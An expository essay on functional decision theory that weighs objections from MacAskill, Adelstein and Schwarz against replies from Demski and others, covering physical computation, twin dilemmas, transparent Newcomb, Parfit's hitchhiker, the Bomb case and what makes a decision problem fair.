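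MacAskill says the problem he raises also affects any account of when one process depends on another that runs a different algorithm. To show this, he would need a reading on which the foreign display has nothing to do with the sum. Such readings exist if any code book is allowed, since one could make "−7336" mean that the next train leaves at noon. The serious version of his objection is that nothing rules out such code books.

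Abram Demski, who defends theories like FDT and commented on MacAskill's draft, thinks FDT is not the only theory that needs facts about which computation a physical system runs. He thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, so someone who denies such facts must also give up this view of the mind. MacAskill might be willing to do that, but anyone who isn't still has to say what the facts are.

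### Could an economy match Fiona's function by accident?

MacAskill also notes that on most accounts of physical computation, one process can run many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to match physical states to the steps of a computation. Some process in the US economy might therefore match Fiona's decision function. When she supposes that the function returns "both boxes", she must then also suppose that the economy goes differently. That difference could easily count for more in her calculation than the million dollars in the box, although the economy clearly has no bearing on how many boxes to take.

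Philosophers of mind debated a similar question long before FDT. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program that consists of a list of states and rules for moving between them. One such program alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can record its state every second and label the first, third and fifth states "A" and the second, fourth and sixth "B". Under these labels, the rock has run the program.

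David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock did, while a program also determines what would happen in states and on inputs that never come up. A calculator that shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 would have shown 7337 if someone had typed 1049 instead, and nothing similar is true of the rock.

Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough. The states of an object with a reliable clock and a dial with many settings can still be labelled to fit any finite-state automaton that takes no input. He therefore described computations as combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of values, one for each part of the automaton. Rules determine each part's next value from the current values and the input. A physical object implements the automaton only if separate parts of the object correspond to separate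 parts of the automaton and would follow its rules from any starting state. In a calculator that adds column by column, for example, one component holds the carried digit, and changing that component would change the next column.

This answers the worry about the economy well. To implement Fiona's decision function in Chalmers's sense, the economy would need a part for each part of her reasoning, and those parts would have to respond correctly to every input she might receive. An accidental match is extremely unlikely for anything as complicated as a human decision. A match that held only for what the economy actually did would be a coincidence, like two calculators that both happen to be pink. Demski agrees that a successful account must exclude accidental matches, and he thinks this requirement is one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

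Chalmers's account also fits FDT less well when two programs compute the same function by different steps. If one adds column by column and the other counts up one at a time, they have different parts and so implement different automata. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes FDT as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm", which suggests that the steps matter. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two calculators "may differ in design", and a commenter on *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?* says that a decision theory should recognise algorithms that are functionally equivalent but built differently.

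FDT's defenders therefore need to describe Fiona's reasoning more coarsely than Chalmers's part-by-part match would. But if they describe it too coarsely, accidental matches come back. For example, every light switch computes a function with only two possible inputs and two possible outputs. Chalmers explains what it takes to implement a given computation, but not which description of her reasoning Fiona should use when she chooses.

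### Working out the twin's answer from one's own

A commenter replying to Adelstein proposes a different test, under which two programs count as the same for FDT's purposes if knowing the output of one helps the agent work out the output of the other. The test is hard to apply to two pocket calculators because we can easily work out both answers without help. But Fiona only needs to identify copies and predictions of herself, and while deliberating she doesn't yet know her own answer.

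The commenter applies the test to a prisoner's dilemma between two programs. One runs in a red room and the other in a blue room. The first is written in a language called C. The second is written in a language called c, which is the same except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. If the first program follows FDT, it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that FDT returns "cooperate" for an agent in a red room whose twin is in a blue room. There is then a complete record of the steps that lead to this answer.
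2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record. The result is a correct record of FDT running in a blue room against a twin in a red room, so FDT returns "cooperate" there as well.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So the twin, which runs FDT in the blue room, also cooperates.
4. If FDT returns "defect" instead, the same steps show that the twin defects.
5. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so the program cooperates.

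The example also fills a gap in FDT's formula. The forum post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* describes the usual graph for two such agents, in which both acts are downstream of what their shared theory outputs in the given situation. But twins in different rooms are in slightly different situations, and FDT's formula has a separate node for each observation. The commenter's proof shows why the "red" and "blue" nodes have to agree.

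Step 2 works only if the program treats the two colours alike. If it had an instruction to defect in blue rooms, swapping the words would give a record of a different program, and the proof would fail. The test should work this way, because only differences that affect the answer should count.

The test also excludes the strange code books. Someone writing a code book that turns a calculator's display into train times would have to look up the times separately. Knowing the sum doesn't help her do that, so under the test the calculator and the trains aren't linked. The economy poses no problem either, unless Fiona could somehow deduce what it will do from her own choice.

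The test has two drawbacks. It makes dependence relative to what the agent can work out, so a clever agent may recognise a twin that a less clever one misses. It also relies on deducing consequences from an output that the function may not have, so it faces the problems of counterpossibles and spurious proofs.

### A twin who chose differently

Adelstein imagines playing a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to him at every moment beforehand, and who defects. Adelstein should apparently defect too, because cooperating would leave him with nothing. But if he defects, the two have been alike throughout, so they seem to run the same algorithm, and under FDT he should cooperate. If he cooperates, they have behaved differently, so they seem to run different algorithms, and he should defect.

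One might object that an agent who bases his choice on his twin's can't be running exactly the same algorithm as the twin. Adelstein therefore stipulates that the agent doesn't do this, and asks what the agent has most reason to do given all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know.

The paradox depends on the idea that two agents run the same algorithm as long as they have behaved alike so far. But a function also covers inputs that haven't come up yet. One program might double every number, while another doubles every number except 1,000, which it turns into zero. The two would agree for years if nobody typed 1,000, but they would never have been computing the same function. The same goes for the twin:

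- If he was running a different function all along, Adelstein has no reason to treat the twin's choice as tied to his own, even if both of them defect.
- If he runs the same function on the same input and nothing goes wrong, he can't choose differently.
- If he runs the same function but some accident, such as a cosmic ray striking his brain, makes him defect, then the link between them is real and has failed on this occasion.

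In each case, which function each man runs doesn't depend on what Adelstein decides, so his reasoning isn't circular. This answer is less convincing if human deliberation can lead to different choices from the same starting point, because then no function determines the choice and the twins share at most a tendency.

Adelstein could still say that nobody in his position can tell which case he is in. The deduction test would help if he could read his twin's code. Otherwise he has to estimate the chance that they share a function. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is better by $999,000 if they share a function and worse by $1,000 if they don't. An FDT agent should therefore cooperate if she thinks the chance is greater than 1 in 1,000.

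### Between a nationality and a simulation

A predictor can predict what Fiona will do without modelling her. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only Fiona's nationality. The predictor might instead know how Fiona has acted before, or might paint the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

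These examples differ more than he allows. Suppose Fiona knows she is English and that the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. The box is then empty whatever she does. As one commenter points out, even EDT might recommend taking both boxes, because no English player ever finds the million. Her decision function did produce her past behaviour, however, much as the calculator in Paris produced the number in the scribe's note, so a prediction based on that behaviour depends to some extent on the function.

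MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates a predictor from a statistical regularity, so FDT's advice must change at an arbitrary point. He begins with a physical process, such as a lesion, that inclines people to take one box and puts money in that box. FDT recommends taking both. He then adds a person who looks at the lesion and fills the box based on what they see. He assumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend taking one box because somebody is making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter so much.

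But FDT's defenders don't have to say this. Another commenter notes that the lesion is still upstream of Fiona's decision in the simplest graph of this case. The person who inspects the lesion learns about Fiona's reasoning only from the lesion, so an FDT agent should take both boxes in both cases.

MacAskill's other series of cases is harder to dismiss. The physical process gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full simulation of Fiona. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

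Several commenters reply that good advice often changes suddenly. For example, if the price of a traveller's preferred hotel gradually rises, at some point the traveller should switch to another. Demski adds that CDT's advice can change just as abruptly when a small adjustment to a coin makes one causal structure slightly more likely than another.

This reply is incomplete, because at the traveller's switching point the two hotels are equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference to her. But if each process in the series either computes Fiona's function or doesn't, one-boxing would be $1,000 worse just before the crucial change and, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, $979,000 better just after it.

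FDT's defenders can avoid this leap if dependence comes in degrees. Demski illustrates the idea with MacAskill's example of the Scots. Suppose Fiona is Scottish, 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale has something to do with why she takes both boxes. When she imagines taking one box instead, she might imagine the tale's other readers doing the same. That would shift the Scottish average a little, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

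Let d be the increase in the chance of a full box when Fiona supposes that her function returns "one box" instead of "both boxes". One-boxing gains her d × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so it is better when d exceeds 0.001. If d rises smoothly from 0 for a lesion to 0.98 for a 99% accurate simulation, FDT's advice still switches at d = 0.001, but the two options are equally good there. In that case, MacAskill's series is no more of a problem than the hotels.

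This answer faces an objection from Adelstein, who doubts that anyone can measure such dependence without simply counting correlations. Demski's fairy tale makes partial dependence intuitive, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it. It doesn't explain why the other readers of the tale should change their choices along with Fiona, but not everyone who grew up in the same town.

### A friend who knows her fairly well

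FDT has the most trouble with the most familiar kind of predictor, a person who roughly understands Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a calculator that has a rare fault doesn't fit such a person well, because the calculator is still built to compute sums, whereas a friend who guesses what Fiona will do may never compute anything like her decision function.

Chalmers's account doesn't help here, because nothing in the friend's brain is likely to match Fiona's reasoning part by part. The deduction test helps if the friend predicts Fiona by following her argument. Suppose the friend thinks, "Fiona follows FDT, so I'll work out what FDT recommends." Fiona can then assume that the argument ends in "both boxes" and deduce that her friend would have reached the same conclusion.

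Most friends also rely on hunches. To connect a prediction based on a hunch to her decision function, Fiona must assume that her friend is usually right. That assumption is statistical, and if she may use it, it is hard to see why she may not also assume that smokers usually have the lesion. She would then give up smoking, as an EDT agent does.

Dependence can also be a matter of degree. Suppose that the friend is right 80% of the time, whichever choice Fiona makes. The chance of a full box is then 80% if Fiona takes one box and 20% if she takes both, a difference of 60 percentage points. Some of this difference comes from the friend's understanding of Fiona's reasoning, and the rest comes from things that merely correlate with her reasoning. With a million dollars at stake, the exact split hardly matters, because Fiona should take one box if the friend's understanding of her reasoning accounts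 for more than a tenth of a percentage point.

When the prizes are smaller, it matters a great deal how much of the difference Fiona's reasoning accounts for. In Adelstein's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds at most $2,000, so one-boxing is better only if the difference is more than 50 points. An EDT agent counts all 60 points and takes one box. Fiona should also take one box if her reasoning accounts for 55 of them, but she should take both if it accounts for 40. Nobody has proposed a way to find out how many points her reasoning accounts for.

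## Is it rational to take an option one can see is worse?

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and Fiona, who follows FDT, can see $1,000,000 in box B and $1,000 in box A. She takes only box B, although the predictor has gone and nobody would punish her for taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the most common view is that she should take both. Critics see her choice as a mild case of a serious fault, because the same reasoning can lead an FDT agent to choose a painful death over paying $100.

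### How Fiona responds to what she sees

Gary Drescher published the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in 2006. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills box B only if she expects the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full.

Eve and Carl both condition on what they see. Given that box B is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so each takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so they almost always find box B empty.

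Fiona doesn't condition on what she sees, so she goes on using the probabilities she had before she looked. Seeing a full box only tells her to set the node for what FDT returns in that case. If box B were empty, a different node would control her act. Let q be the chance that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. She then compares two outputs for the "full" node:

- "One box": 99% of the time, the predictor foresees this, box B is full, and Fiona gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time, box B is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
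- "Both boxes": 1% of the time, the predictor makes a mistake and fills box B, and Fiona gets $1,001,000. The other 99% of the time, box B is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $10,010 + $990q.

Leaving the thousand when box B is full is better whatever the value of q, the probability that Fiona takes the thousand when box B is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the total for taking it as "$110,00" plus $990q. Their formula for this problem also conditions on Fiona having seen a full box, but they rightly leave that condition out of their sums, since it would give her the same figures as Carl. The correct value of q is 1, because the prediction depends only on what Fiona would do on seeing a full box, so she loses nothing by taking the thousand when box B is empty. Leaving the thousand when the box is full is therefore worth $990,010, and taking it is worth $11,000.

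Fiona evaluates taking both boxes as she does in the ordinary version, by imagining a world in which box B is probably empty. This is strange here because she can see the million dollars in the box.

Dai's urn example showed that an agent can reason in this way and still learn from experience, but MacAskill offers a counterexample in which someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill takes FDT to recommend avocado, because it was the better choice by her earlier beliefs. Demski replies that an FDT agent uses her earlier beliefs to judge responses to evidence. By those beliefs, the best plan is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, so she eats the hummus. An FDT agent behaves like an ordinary learner as long as what she sees doesn't depend on how she would respond to it.

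### Paying the driver

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent considers being left to die as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once Eve or Carl is in the city, paying is a pure loss, so neither would pay, but Fiona would. Eve and Carl know they wouldn't pay and can't honestly promise to, so the driver almost always leaves them behind.

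Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is exactly the same problem as the one with transparent boxes. Setting the outcomes side by side shows that they are right:

| Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and keeps the money | $0 | Box B is full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Box B is full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Box B is empty, takes both | $1,000 |

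Each value on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one on the left, and adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which option is better. If the driver misjudges honest promises as often as lies, someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and someone who wouldn't loses $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as between Fiona's $990,010 and $11,000.

But many people would pay the driver and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the stories are told, since one draws attention to a pile of money and the other to a death. If the hitchhiker didn't pay, she would also be betraying someone who saved her life. A critic can agree and say that the promise makes paying seem right. We can test this by supposing that the driver is an unfeeling machine that wants her to burn the $1,000 in the street. Anyone who would still burn the money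 should also leave the thousand in box A, but anyone who would now keep it gets no reason from the hitchhiker case to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from precommitment. With enough warning, Eve and Carl would both bind themselves to leaving the thousand. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. But a causal theorist can agree that binding oneself is rational and still deny that this makes it rational to act as if one had. Someone who has bound herself either has no choice later or faces a penalty for taking both boxes, but Fiona is free to take both without penalty.

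They also argue that Eve would pay for a blindfold, because if she can't see into the boxes she is in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something, so this looks bad for EDT. It is less of a problem for CDT, because Carl takes both boxes whether or not he can see into them and has no use for a blindfold.

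### Paying after a lost toss

Fiona gives up money in both cases, but she ends up with a million dollars in one and her life in the other. In counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss problem that Dai used to illustrate UDT, she gets nothing in return. Before the toss, being willing to pay $100 after losing has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of the $10,000 prize minus half of the $100. After losing, the agent knows that she won't get the $10,000, but an FDT agent pays anyway, as a UDT agent does.

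A MIRI researcher who commented on MacAskill's essay gives a more familiar version. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, staking two dollars for every dollar the agent stakes. Nobody enforces the bet, and the predictor honours it only with people who would pay if they lost. Someone who never accepts a certain loss wouldn't pay after losing, so they can't profit from such bets, however good the odds.

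These calculations depend on what counts as "in advance". Once the agent has heard the offer, but before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $4,950. Before she had heard of any such predictor, she might have thought she was just as likely to meet one who takes $10,000 from winners who would have paid. Being willing to pay would then lose her $50 on average. FDT's formula separates the agent's beliefs, P, from her observation, x, but doesn't specify whether hearing the offer belongs in P or in x. This difficulty doesn't arise in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples because the agent takes the description of each problem for granted.

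### The box with a bomb in it

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and left the box empty if the simulation chose Left. The predictor, who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her, and will never face a predictor again.

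MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on his essay points out that this matters. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the predictor learned only what the agent does when there is no bomb. Even an FDT agent can then take Right when she sees a bomb, because her response to seeing it didn't affect the prediction. The case works as MacAskill intends only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note.

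Suppose it did, and let D be the dollar value the agent places on avoiding this death. If her decision function returns "Left", the bomb is there only if the predictor has made a mistake, which has a one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) chance, so her expected loss is D ÷ 10²⁴. If it returns "Right", she almost certainly pays $100. "Left" is better as long as D is less than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Unless she values her life more highly than that, FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb in it.

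The argument works without the huge numbers, though they make the case vivid. If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker does, FDT recommends Left whenever the predictor errs less than once in 10,000 predictions.

MacAskill thinks that taking an option one can see is worse violates one of the most basic requirements on any decision theory, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each option would bring her, she should choose the option with the highest payoff. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, and here there is none. Someone might object that nobody is ever completely certain of anything, but he says a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

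Adelstein makes the same point about benefits. He describes taking Left as setting oneself on fire for no benefit. FDT's defenders have told him that this is unfair, because an agent disposed to take Left benefits from that disposition on average. He answers that, at the moment of choice, she knows the act will bring her no benefit.

Bomb is an objection to ignoring what one has seen when comparing options, though it is sometimes used as an argument against acausal reasoning in general. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features of FDT. An agent who intervened on the output of her decision function but conditioned on seeing the bomb would take Right, just as she would take both transparent boxes. An updateless CDT agent would take Left without any acausal reasoning, since following the rule "take Left" would have caused the simulation to choose Left and the predictor to leave the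 bomb out.

Several commenters reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The agent is already in the city, she knows the payoff of each option, and she would do better by keeping the money. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle, though they may find another reason to avoid the bomb.

### Does it matter that this almost never happens?

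The usual defence of taking Left is that an FDT agent almost never sees the bomb. Out of every 10²⁴ agents who would take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100 each. Demski compares objecting to taking Left with complaining about a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses, and the MIRI researcher compares it with mocking the passengers on a crashed plane for having boarded.

Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over the whole process. MacAskill's problem begins when the agent can already see the bomb. If he had left out the predictor and said only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100, an FDT agent would pay the $100. But he does include a predictor, so Demski thinks the predictor's accuracy should count.

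Game theorists have standard terms for this disagreement. They can draw the whole process as a tree that branches at each chance event and each choice. An optimal strategy does best on average from the start of the tree. A subgame-optimal strategy must also do best from every later point the agent could reach. FDT recommends the optimal strategy, and CDT the subgame-optimal one. Demski points out that drawing this tree doesn't require supposing anything mathematically impossible. He says he aims to show that FDT does the best thing in a coherent sense, whether or not others accept that sense.

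He succeeds, so it is hard to maintain that taking Left is incoherent. But the comparison with gambling doesn't show that it is wise. A gambler who has lost her bet can't undo it, and a passenger can't get off a falling plane, but Fiona can still pay $100 and live. She is more like a gambler who has lost a bet that nobody can collect on and is deciding whether to give up her life to settle it. She was very unlikely to lose, so the bet was a good one, but her critics don't dispute that.

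Another commenter suspects that the example relies on people's poor grasp of tiny probabilities. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they take far greater risks whenever they cross a road. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, which makes the case less gruesome but doesn't remove the objection. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $100, so FDT still recommends Left. Yet an agent who can see that Left will cost her $1,000 still seems foolish to take it.

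Adelstein also has a case in which the bad situation isn't rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates Adelstein to find out whether he would painfully cut off his own leg thirty years after waking, and wakes him only if he would. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time. Under FDT, he should cut off his leg when the thirty years are up, although by then he is certainly awake and gains nothing by it. Almost everyone with this disposition wakes up and has to cut off a leg.

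This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker problem, with a leg in place of $1,000 and a delay of thirty years. A defender of FDT who pays the driver has no good way to avoid concluding that the man should give up his leg, but she can at least say that he got thirty years of waking life because he was someone who would do this. The person who takes the bomb can't say anything similar, because her disposition to take Left, which normally saves $100, has saved her nothing this time and is about to kill her.

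### Could she be the simulation?

Some defenders say that an agent who sees the bomb can't be sure that she is the real person. The predictor ran a simulation of her that also saw the bomb and presumably had the same thoughts. If she is the simulation, choosing Left harms nobody and causes the predictor to leave the box empty for the real person. On this view, taking Left makes sense for ordinary causal reasons.

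One commenter says that, given the numbers in the problem, the agent is almost certainly the simulation. This is true of an agent disposed to take Left. Her simulation always sees a bomb, but the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases, so someone with her thoughts who sees a bomb is very probably the simulation. But an agent disposed to take Right sees a bomb nearly every time, just as her simulation does. If she counts the two equally, she has about a 50% chance of being real, and therefore of burning to death if she takes Left. The argument therefore works only for someone who already expects to take Left.

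Adelstein replies to the simulation argument that he knows he isn't the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. He adds that decision theorists normally assume a self-interested agent. If he were the simulation, he would care about himself and not about somebody outside who might save $100, so he would have no reason to choose Left.

Adelstein's first answer is open to doubt. An accurate simulation of him would also conclude that it was conscious and infer that it was the real person. If his consciousness affects how he reasons, the simulation won't reliably predict what he will do. Otherwise, he and the simulation reach the same conclusion, and he has to claim that his is right because he has evidence that the simulation lacks. This view is possible, but it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

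His second answer is stronger, and even some people sympathetic to theories like FDT accept it. One commenter distinguishes caring about "me" from caring about how the world goes. Dai's UDT evaluates whole histories of the world and has no way to mark one person in a history as "me", so a UDT agent has to care about her copies. People plausibly do care about themselves in particular, and the commenter thinks this version of MacAskill's argument works for them. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. But both commenters agree that if she made no commitment and now sees the bomb, it would be rational for her to take Right.

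FDT's defenders would do better to drop the simulation reply. The calculation that favours Left doesn't include the possibility that the agent is simulated, so it would give the same result if the predictor had worked out her choice on paper.

### Making the bad outcome impossible

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* expresses a related idea in its title. Suppose that the predictor in Bomb never makes mistakes. An agent who would take Left and burn on seeing a bomb can then never see one, because that would contradict the description of the problem, so she never burns. Demski explains that the process for putting agents into the situation fails when applied to her.

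The reply works well for a perfect predictor, because an FDT agent could then never see the bomb. But MacAskill's predictor is fallible, so his case is consistent even for an agent who takes Left. One commenter therefore weakens the slogan to say that decisions are for making bad outcomes unlikely. This is the defence based on rarity again, and it has the same weakness, because the agent can already see the bomb and nothing she does now will make it unlikely.

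Her certainty about the predictor is also unrealistic. A real person who saw a bomb and was firmly resolved to take Left should suspect that someone had misinformed her about the predictor, since lies and misunderstandings are much more common than one in a trillion trillion. An FDT agent could allow for this from the start. Let r be the chance, before she looks, that the story is false and the bomb is in Left whatever she would choose. Taking Left then has an expected cost of at least r × D. If she values her life at $1,000,000, she should take Right if r is greater than 1 in 10,000. So FDT would almost never recommend taking a visible bomb in practice. MacAskill can still stipulate that the agent knows the story is true, and a theory of rational choice should handle that case.

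### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Both sides accept that an agent disposed to take Left does better on average. MacAskill and Adelstein conclude that the disposition is good to have, but still regard the act as irrational. They see no conflict, because judging a disposition is different from judging an act. MacAskill compares this with chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb about their queens and rooks than by thinking only about checkmate.

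Parfit had defended a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) under the name "rational irrationality". In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so the threats no longer move him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. MacAskill dislikes Parfit's phrase because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational.

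Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation. They think the correct theory of rationality should be worth using by its own standards. A CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would, if she could, make herself stop following CDT in future problems. Some causal theorists accept this and say it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for decision procedures that we should keep according to our best theory. Adelstein replies that they are assuming what they need to prove, since nobody has shown that beneficial dispositions produce only rational acts.

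The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, shows that the dispute is about more than the word "rational", even though everyone agrees that it is good to be someone who pays the driver. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would get the money before the time comes to drink, and she wouldn't have to drink to keep it. But she knows that by then she will have no reason to drink, so she can't intend to, and she doesn't get the million.

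An FDT agent can intend to drink because she thinks drinking is rational and really will drink. Someone who agrees with MacAskill also wants to have the intention, but she believes that carrying it out would be a mistake. She needs a drug, a binding contract, a habit or a moral conviction to form it anyway. Many people have such habits and convictions, which is why they keep promises to strangers. But someone who can rely only on her own reasoning will do worse if she thinks the act is irrational.

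David Gauthier, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners, looked for a position between these two. He had argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In a 1994 article, he narrowed this to something like the following test. It is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent expects to end up at least as well off as she would have been if she had never adopted it. He didn't write about Bomb, but his test separates the cases neatly:

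| Case | What the disposition has brought her | Gauthier's test | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Her life | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, box B full | $1,000,000 | Leave the thousand | Leave the thousand |
| Toxin puzzle, after the money arrives | $1,000,000 | Drink | Drink |
| Counterfactual mugging, after losing | Nothing | Refuse | Pay |
| Bomb, with the bomb visible | Nothing | Take Right | Take Left |

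The test fits many people's intuitions, including those of people who would pay the driver but would not burn to death to save $100. Both sides can object to it, though. A causal theorist will say that the hitchhiker already has her life, so paying for it now is as pointless as paying after a lost toss. An FDT agent will say that the test is costly, because anyone facing counterfactual mugging would pay up to $4,950 before the toss to stop being bound by the test.

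## Do agents who follow FDT end up better off?

FDT's defenders accept some odd-looking acts because they think agents who follow the theory get more of what they want overall. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for believing it. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they imagine hearing that a beloved daughter has adopted FDT. They say supporters of any decision theory should be pleased, because she will get more out of life. They think it would be strange if another theory were correct, since loving parents would then want to hide the textbooks that taught it.

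### "Why ain'cha rich?"

This argument is older than FDT. One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price spelled it out in 2012. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem earn more on average than people who take both, and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT recommends an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed later wrote that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn, a line quoted in the philosophical dialogue *Newcomb University*.

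Causal theorists such as David Lewis and James Joyce accept that one-boxers end up richer but reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. On their view, two-boxers end up poorer because less money was available to them, which doesn't show that they chose badly.

In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe tells a one-boxer named Erica that comparing their winnings is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Chloe says that in the same circumstances she would have ended up richer than Erica, whatever the prediction. Ian Wells also thinks that causal theorists have a good reply when asked why they aren't rich. He then describes a new problem in which, he argues, EDT agents are the ones who should have to answer that question.

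David Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich* (1981) that no predictor could richly reward people for acts that are irrational according to EDT. If the predictor convincingly announces that she has already rewarded everyone who will do a certain thing, doing it is good news, so EDT recommends it. So two-boxers can't answer the question "Why ain'cha rich?" by inventing a version of Newcomb's problem in which EDT agents are the ones who end up poor. But Lewis's argument works only if agents can't see the reward before they choose. When both boxes are transparent, EDT agents take both and almost always find box B empty, so FDT agents can ask them the same question.

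Critics of CDT ask its followers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Adam Bales (2018) argues in *Richness and rationality* that the debate over this question ends in deadlock. FDT's defenders need to break that deadlock, because their main argument relies on a version of the same question, which they put to EDT agents as well.

### What makes a problem fair?

Anyone can invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose the option that comes first alphabetically. Its followers do badly in most problems, but they do very well if a predictor pays them and punishes everyone else. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way.

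Yudkowsky and Soares reply that other problems already show that the alphabetical theory is bad. Whether one-boxing is rational, however, is the point in dispute, so causal theorists can't assume that it isn't. They also say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, because it ignores how people reach their decisions. A follower of any theory can get the million by predictably taking one box.

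Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. A problem is unfair by this standard if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT agents can lose in unfair problems, as followers of any theory can. But they say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which an FDT agent does worse than a follower of a rival theory.

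Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of fairness isn't precise enough. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl and Eve might win. The outcome depends only on what each player does, so the game seems to count as fair, although it is obviously rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like Carl. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

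Schwarz objects that the definition also leaves open what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents in fair problems. If it means that the outcome would be different if she acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what a player earns there depends partly on the contents of box B, which they think she can't control. There may be a reading on which FDT agents earn more in the long run in many fair problems, but Schwarz thinks it would be tailored to FDT.

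*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a later post by Schwarz, describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A player may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A demon has worked out what the player would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The opaque box contains a million dollars if the player would take two boxes there, and nothing if the player would take one. Everyone who understands these rules takes both boxes. Carl, who would take two boxes in the original problem, leaves with $1,001,000, and Fiona, who would take one, leaves with $1,000.

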